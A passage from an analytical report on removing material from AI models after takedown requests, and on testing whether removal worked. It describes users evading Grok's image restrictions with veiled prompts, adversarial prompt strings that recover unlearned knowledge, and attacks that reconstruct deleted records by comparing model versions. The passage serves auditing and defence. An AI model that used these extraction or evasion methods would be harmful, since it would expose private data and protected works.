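A provider could instead train its model only on material unlikely to attract requests, and keep contested works in a separate searchable store. When a user asks about the song, the system looks up the lyric and adds it to the prompt. If the publisher withdraws permission, the provider deletes the lyric from the store and updates the index, which should take minutes. The CNIL confirms that it is technically feasible to honor people's data protection rights in a knowledge base of this kind, even when it isn't in the weights.

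The disadvantages of looking lyrics up in a separate store arise before any removal. Each lookup takes time and gives the model more text to process. The model may also write less well about music if it trained on few modern songs, and it can easily recite a lyric when the whole text is in its prompt. Many commercial chatbots already look things up this way, but they have generally also trained on large amounts of web text, so a lyric that is no longer in the store may still be in the weights.

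*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train works into weights that can later be removed. The researchers first train a model on public data. Each data owner then freezes a copy of that model and trains an additional module beside it on their own files. Because every module learns to work with the same frozen model, the researchers can later combine the modules without training them together. A router chooses which modules process each token. To withdraw their data, an owner has their module removed, and the rest of the model continues to work without retraining.

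When the researchers removed a module trained on news, the model became worse at writing news, and its results on unrelated tasks hardly changed. They also compared four versions of the model on a range of tests:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo with maths, code and educational modules | 47.8 |
| Ordinary joint training with the same computing power and half the data | 46.3 |
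| Ordinary joint training on all the data with twice the computing power | 51.5 |

The ability to remove data therefore lowered FlexOlmo's score by 3.7 points compared with the best alternative, which took twice as much computation to train. In a larger test, a version of FlexOlmo with three modules scored higher than an ordinary model but needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer.

Modules can memorise text too. The researchers gave FlexOlmo the openings of 10,000 maths documents and tried ten times to get the rest of each one. They recovered 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% from a model that had never trained on the maths data. If those documents had been private, removing the module would have removed a real risk of exposing them.

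This design would suit a publisher that licenses its whole catalogue for three years, since the provider could detach the module when the licence ends. It is less suitable for a request about one song, because the publisher would have to give up the whole module or retrain it without that song. In the experiments, training a module took 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public model needed, so retraining might take hours rather than weeks. The model could still reproduce the lyric if a fan page containing it had slipped into the public part's training data. The singer's home address would probably be in the public part, so detaching a module wouldn't remove it.

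FlexOlmo is a research project whose full version has 37 billion weights. As with SISA, no large commercial provider is publicly known to use such modules to handle takedown requests.

### When customers keep the old version

Once a provider has trained a clean model, it still has to stop people from using the old one. This should be easy for a chatbot that runs only on the provider's servers, but business customers often want a model whose behaviour doesn't change. OpenAI lets them lock in a particular version, called a snapshot. Anthropic still offers Fable 5 alongside newer Fable models and promises not to retire it before 9 June 2027.

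Someone who sent Anthropic a request on 1 February 2026, just after Fable 5's data cutoff, might therefore see the old model stay in use for more than 16 months. A filter could protect that person in the meantime if it covered every version, not only the newest. The provider could also retire a version early if the material was dangerous enough, though this would cause some problems for customers who had built products on it.

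A provider that hands over the weights has less control. What the GDPR requires then depends on how the provider distributed the model, as Graßhoff and colleagues set out:

| Distribution | What the provider must do after erasing the data | Who may keep the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Online service only | Update the model on its own servers | Nobody, once the provider retires the old version |
| Weights sent to particular customers | Tell each recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (Article 19) | Customers who ignore the notice |
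| Weights published for anyone | Take reasonable steps to tell others who control the data, considering technology and cost (Article 17(2)) | Anyone who has downloaded them |

Article 19 also covers corrections, but the duty for published data doesn't. If an open-weight model falsely described the singer as a criminal, asking for erasure instead of correction would give her a better claim to have other companies told.

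Neither article sets a deadline in days for the notice. Notice alone doesn't replace the distributed copies, so the CNIL advises providers to send customers an updated model and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only a regularly updated version. It also recommends encouraging people with earlier versions to delete them, and announcing updates publicly so that people like the singer can see how far a company has carried out their requests.

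A useful contract would set a deadline for installing the update and require the customer to confirm that it has deleted the old weights and to pass the update on to its own customers. If a model goes from its developer to a software company, then to a hospital group and then to a clinic, and each recipient has 30 days to act, the clinic could still be using the old version almost three months after the developer sent the new one.

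### Derived models that nobody can trace

Many recipients train a model further, merge it with other models and distribute the result, which somebody else may then change again. Graßhoff and colleagues call these derivatives "models in the dark". Companies in such a chain usually know who they got a model from and who they gave it to, but not who comes earlier or later in the chain.

Suppose the singer finds her address in a customer service chatbot. The company that runs it may not have access to the original training data or know that the address came from a model two steps earlier. It can block the address in its own product, but other products based on that earlier model will still contain it. Article 19 doesn't help much, because it requires companies to notify the recipients of their data, not their suppliers. If she complains to the original developer instead, the developer may not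 know that the chatbot exists.

Updating an original model doesn't fix the models derived from it. Each company that built a derivative has to repeat its own changes on the new weights, then test the result again. If the derivative is a merged model, the company may have to wait until the developers of several originals have provided clean versions.

Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like the one in ordinary software. One obstacle is size, since a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and sending it to 10,000 recipients means transferring 1.4 million gigabytes. People could also switch the updates off, especially if they use the model for something its developer wants to prevent.

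Updates also bring a privacy risk. Graßhoff and colleagues cite attacks in which someone compares a model before and after removal and uses the differences to reconstruct the removed data. With a published model, anyone can keep both versions. The singer's request could therefore help a skilled attacker who saved the old file find her address. A provider can reduce this risk by removing many people's data in one update and making other changes at the same time, which is another reason to process requests in batches.

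### What a deadline can reach once weights are public

Meta's Llama models had passed one billion downloads by March 2025. A deadline can require Meta to change what it offers on its download page, but that doesn't change the copies already on other people's computers, many of which may never connect to Meta again.

The Swiss developers of Apertus, an open-weight language model, try to handle requests both before and after release. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, they filtered the training data to respect websites' requests to be excluded, including requests made after the pages were collected. For later requests, they promise in the model's use policy, quoted in the forum discussion *Apertus*, to provide a file of digital fingerprints for personal data that people have asked to have deleted. Anyone who runs the model can download the file and use it to filter the outputs.

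The policy strongly advises users to download and apply the filter every six months. If the developers add the singer's address to the filter immediately, a user who follows this advice will start blocking it within six months, and after three months on average. This delay is no longer than many retraining cycles, and the filter costs very little. But the developers can't make anyone install it, and a stalker would have no reason to.

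Add-on files that imitate one person are easier to remove. The usual kind, a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), contains a small set of extra weights trained on pictures or recordings of that person. A LoRA might store two grids of 4,096 by 16 weights, about 131,000 numbers in total, instead of changing a full grid of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million. The user loads the file alongside a general model, which then imitates that person on request.

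Such a file has a web address and a single purpose, so its host can delete it as quickly as a photo, without harming the general model or its other users. The NO FAKES bill would cover a file like this as a tool for copying one person. Two well-known sites for sharing models are Hugging Face, which hosts many kinds, and Civitai, which specialises in image generators. In May 2025 Civitai stopped allowing models that depict real people, so the singer shouldn't have to argue that a particular file there is harmful. A general ban also protects people who don't know that someone has made a model of them.

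A site still has to find the files. Uploaders can leave out the singer's name. Anyone who trains the add-on for a few more steps, or merges it into a general model, gets a file with a different fingerprint that may imitate her just as well. To catch these versions, the site would have to load suspicious files, generate pictures and compare them with her face.

People who downloaded the add-on before the site deleted it can keep using it offline or upload it elsewhere. The CNIL recommends keeping download records for shared training datasets. A site that did the same for add-ons could ask those people to delete their copies, but it would have no way to check whether they had.

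## Showing that a request has been met

Suppose the chatbot's provider tells the publisher on the last day of a deadline that it has dealt with the lyric. If the publisher asks for the song once and gets a refusal, that proves little, because the chatbot may answer differently next time. The two sides need a test that allows for this variation. The provider has met the deadline if its fix was running by the due date and passes the test.

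### Defining the test

A usable test has four parts, and the parties should agree on them before anyone sees the results.

| Part | The publisher and the chatbot | The singer and the video service |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 50 ways of asking for the song, by title, first line or subject | 50 uploads of her photos and recordings, in varied light and with varied background noise |
| Measure | The longest run of words that matches the lyric | A similarity score from face and voice recognition software |
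| Threshold | Ten matching words or more count as a failure | A score at which people usually recognise her counts as a failure |
| Samples | 60 answers to each prompt, 3,000 in all | Six clips from each upload, 300 in all |

A ten-word limit would catch the 15-word passage that the Munich court protected but miss a close paraphrase, so a person should also read some of the answers that pass.

The tester also has to use the same settings as the real product. Many researchers test unlearning with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Commercial chatbots usually pick with some randomness, which can bring out material that greedy decoding hides. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the difference on a small Llama model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. They asked each question up to 128 times and recorded how often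 at least one answer revealed the fact.

| Model | Fact revealed in one answer | Fact revealed in at least one of 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| After NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Retrained without the material | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| After RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model had never seen the facts, so it must have guessed them. A test about facts therefore needs a baseline that allows for guessing, or a provider could fail it with a model that never learned them. RULE's score is far below that baseline, which helps someone who wants an output to stop but also means that the model doesn't behave like one that never learned the material. A test for a long lyric needs no such baseline, because a model will almost never guess 50 tokens in the right order.

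### What a clean result proves

If each answer has a probability q of failing and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n answers is (1 − q)^n. It drops to 5% when q is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the tester needs at least 2,995 answers with no failures.

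| Clean answers | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million comparable requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The word "comparable" in the last column is important because the rate applies only to requests for the song. If a million people use the chatbot each day but only 500 ask for the song, a rate of one in 1,000 means the chatbot recites it about once every two days.

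A rule that allows no failures can also reject good fixes. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 answers is ten times better than the test requires, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 answers. Testing about 4,750 answers and allowing one failure gives the publisher the same assurance and cuts the chance of rejecting this chatbot to about 8%.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which is only roughly true. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same assumption but warns that conditions on the provider's servers can affect many answers at once, so the real uncertainty may be greater. The limit of one in 1,000 also applies only to the average over the 50 prompts. A single prompt with 60 clean answers could still fail about one time in 20, and a 51st prompt might behave quite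 differently.

Providers should publish these numbers along with the result. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that the counts AI developers report for safety tests can mean different things, such as the number of attempts at one task or the number of tasks, each attempted 30 times. It also notes that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't give the number of trials or explain its rounding.

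An average over many requests can mislead too. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that average accuracy hides leaks from the most exposed records. A provider may have removed 99% of contested songs while its model still reproduces the publisher's lyric, so the publisher should ask for the result for that lyric.

### Ordinary prompts and determined users

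The table above shows how often ordinary users will see the lyric, provided that the test prompts resemble what they type. It is little guide to how often someone trying to extract the lyric will succeed, because that person can drop the prompts that fail and repeat the one that works best. If the best prompt works once in 200 attempts on average, 200 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

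A test made up of direct requests could have found no problem with Grok even while users were getting around xAI's new restrictions. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported in June that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating publicly. According to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), users described scenes in veiled terms instead of asking for them directly.

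The second test should therefore give skilled people, or software that tries new prompts automatically, a fixed amount of time and let them adapt their prompts as they go. This can be much more efficient than asking thousands of fixed questions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines an attack that succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe model and once in ten against a safe one. One failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 clean answers in a test meant to tell a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000.

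An attack that works equally well on every model cannot test whether a particular model retains the material, however often it succeeds. OpenAI's 13 puzzles in the Munich case are probably attacks of this kind, because a chatbot that had never seen the songs could have assembled the lines from the answers.

### The dispute over unlearning tests

Testing whether material has been removed from a model's weights is even harder. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that the usual tests can make unlearning look more or less successful than it is.

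One of these methods trains the unlearned model a little more and checks whether the removed knowledge returns. The paper discusses an earlier experiment in which researchers used unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, which lowered its score on multiple-choice questions about the subject from 64.4% to 29.9%. After they trained it on five samples of material it was supposed to keep, its score rose to 62.4%.

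The extra training might have taught the model something, so the improvement doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. Feng and colleagues tested whether this can happen with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so couldn't have been trained on its invented authors. They trained it on 100 to 500 questions about some of the authors, and it became significantly better at questions about the others. The authors are unrelated, so the model had presumably learned patterns in how the questions were written.

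A prompt can also supply the answers. One attack uses software to find a string of 100 tokens that makes a model reveal what it has unlearned. The researchers estimate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits of information, enough for the right answers to 55% of the biology questions, which take up about 1,430 bits. They made one of these strings with a copy of a small Llama model that they had trained on the test questions. Adding it to the prompts raised the score of the original model, which had not undergone any unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

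The score also depended on the question format. With an attack string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it only had to choose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer.

Feng and colleagues conclude that a test should add as little information as possible and match how people will really use the model. They tested only a few unlearning methods, on academic datasets, so their results show that these flaws exist but not how common they are. Five samples seem too few to teach a model that much biology, so the jump to 62.4% probably reveals knowledge that the unlearning had only hidden. Their objection is stronger against tests that use hundreds of examples.

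These findings suggest that the publisher should ask for the song in free text, using prompts that contain none of the words it hopes to find. A tester who trains the model further should run the same procedure on a comparison song released after the model's training data ends, because any lines of that song that appear must come from the test.

### Auditing as a game

A provider that expects nobody to check has little reason to spend money on removal. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a provider and a regulator. The provider chooses how thoroughly to delete, measured by the ε in the formal definition of removal; a higher ε means weaker deletion. The regulator chooses how many tests to run (m) and fines the provider if it fails any of them.

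In the simplest version, the chance of catching the provider is:

1 − e^(−mε)

The regulator pays c for each test and collects a fine p when it finds a violation. If it takes ε as given, its best number of tests is ln(pε/c) ÷ ε, or zero when ε is no higher than c/p. With a fine worth 20 tests, this gives:

| Weakness of deletion (ε) | Best number of tests | Chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
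| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

Careless deletion takes fewer tests to detect, which leads to the paper's main result. As people ask for more data to be deleted, full compliance damages the model more, and the provider deletes less thoroughly. The regulator should at first inspect more, but if fines are high, it can inspect less after a certain point and still catch more violations. In the simulations, this happened once requests covered 3.7% of the training data with a fine worth 30 tests, and 4.5% with a fine worth 20. If fines are low, inspections should keep increasing.

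Lin and colleagues also find that a regulator does better overall by announcing the number of tests in advance, although providers may then delete less thoroughly. In their model, the regulator values the money it collects in fines as well as compliance, so a better result for the regulator may not be better for the singer, who has no interest in the fines.

The model leaves out deadlines and filters, which both matter for takedown requests. Without deadlines, a provider that deletes late looks the same as one that deletes on time. The model also assumes independent tests that are as powerful as the theory allows. Its penalties are harsh on thorough providers. In the simulations, the regulator orders a provider it catches to reach an ε of 0.1, but by the table above, a provider already at that level would face a 50% chance of a fine.

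The experiments used a simple classifier with 7,850 weights, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. The turning point depends on the model, so 3.7% may be wrong for a chatbot. But even thousands of songs are a tiny share of a large chatbot's training text. Regulators therefore shouldn't take the paper as a reason to inspect chatbot makers less when complaints increase.

### Who can do the checking

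| Who checks | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The singer or publisher | An ordinary account | Can find a failure but can't show that material has left the weights |
| The provider | Its own weights, filters and logs | Has a reason to choose an easy test |
| An outside auditor | High-volume access, a version without filters and, for some tests, the weights | Depends on the provider's cooperation, and often on its money |
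| A regulator | Legal power to demand any of these | May lack the staff and equipment to run the tests |

The requester is best placed to notice a failure, and one saved output that reproduces the work is enough to reopen a complaint, as under the music publishers' agreement with Anthropic. But running 3,000 prompts from an ordinary account could take weeks, and the provider might block the account for unusual activity.

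Only someone who can switch off the filter and web search can tell whether the material was removed from the model or is only being filtered from its output. The relearning test that Tran and Woo propose involves training the model further, so the tester needs a copy of the weights or a provider willing to run the test under supervision.

It makes sense for the provider to run the agreed test on every request and for an auditor to repeat a random sample with prompts the provider hasn't seen. Otherwise the provider could pass by blocking only the 50 known prompts. Regulators can then concentrate on providers whose results the auditor can't reproduce. They can also put the burden of proof on the provider. InternetUA reports that Canada's privacy commissioner, in preliminary findings on Grok, had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

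### The risk in comparing old and new versions

Auditors may want to compare a model before and after a removal, but this comparison carries the same privacy risk as publishing both versions. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the risk remains even when the provider has retrained the model without the removed data.

Their attack looks for words that became less likely after the removal. Suppose the old model gives "above" and "over" a probability of 0.5 each as the next word, and the new one gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At one of the researchers' settings, the attacker squares each old probability, divides it by the new one and rescales the results to add up to one. "Above" now gets 0.9, so the attacker can be fairly sure that it was in the deleted text.

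Wu and colleagues tried this on 1,000 invented patient records, assuming that the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth. They counted how often each approach recovered the rest of a record exactly:

| What the attacker has | Records recovered |
|---|---|
| The retrained model only | 0% |
| The old model only | 14% |
| Both | 21% |

Retraining therefore protects patients from anyone who has only the new model. Most of the danger comes from the old model, and comparing the two adds to it. In another test, adding unrelated training data barely weakened the attack, even at ten times the amount of deleted data, and the number of deleted passages made little difference. Handling requests in batches may thus hide an individual less well than hoped. Adding random noise during training worked, but it ruined the model.

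The attack needs the weights of both the old and new models, or word probabilities saved from the old one. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that outsiders rarely have both, because a new version normally replaces the old one. That is true of a chatbot on a company's own servers, but not of an open-weight model. An auditor who receives both versions should work on the provider's machines, publish only the result for each request, and delete any copies afterward.

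### Testing again after an update

A passed test covers only the version tested. Further training or compression can bring removed material back, and a new system prompt, a changed filter or more random sampling of words can also alter the result. The provider should therefore test again after any of these changes.

Full tests would soon become expensive, because a provider with 10,000 past requests would have to generate 30 million answers after every update. It could start with 300 answers per request, or 3 million in all, which would catch nearly any fix that now fails more than once in 100 attempts. If someone has accidentally switched off a filter and the lyric appears in half of the answers, ten prompts will almost certainly reveal it. The provider could save the full test for requests where a single failure would do serious harm, such as those about home addresses or intimate images.

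Testing will still miss some faults. If 1,000 of the 10,000 fixes had worsened to a failure rate of exactly one in 100, about 50 would pass the shorter test by luck. People who made requests therefore need a way to report a recurrence without proving their identity or ownership again, and the provider should add each prompt they report to its next test.
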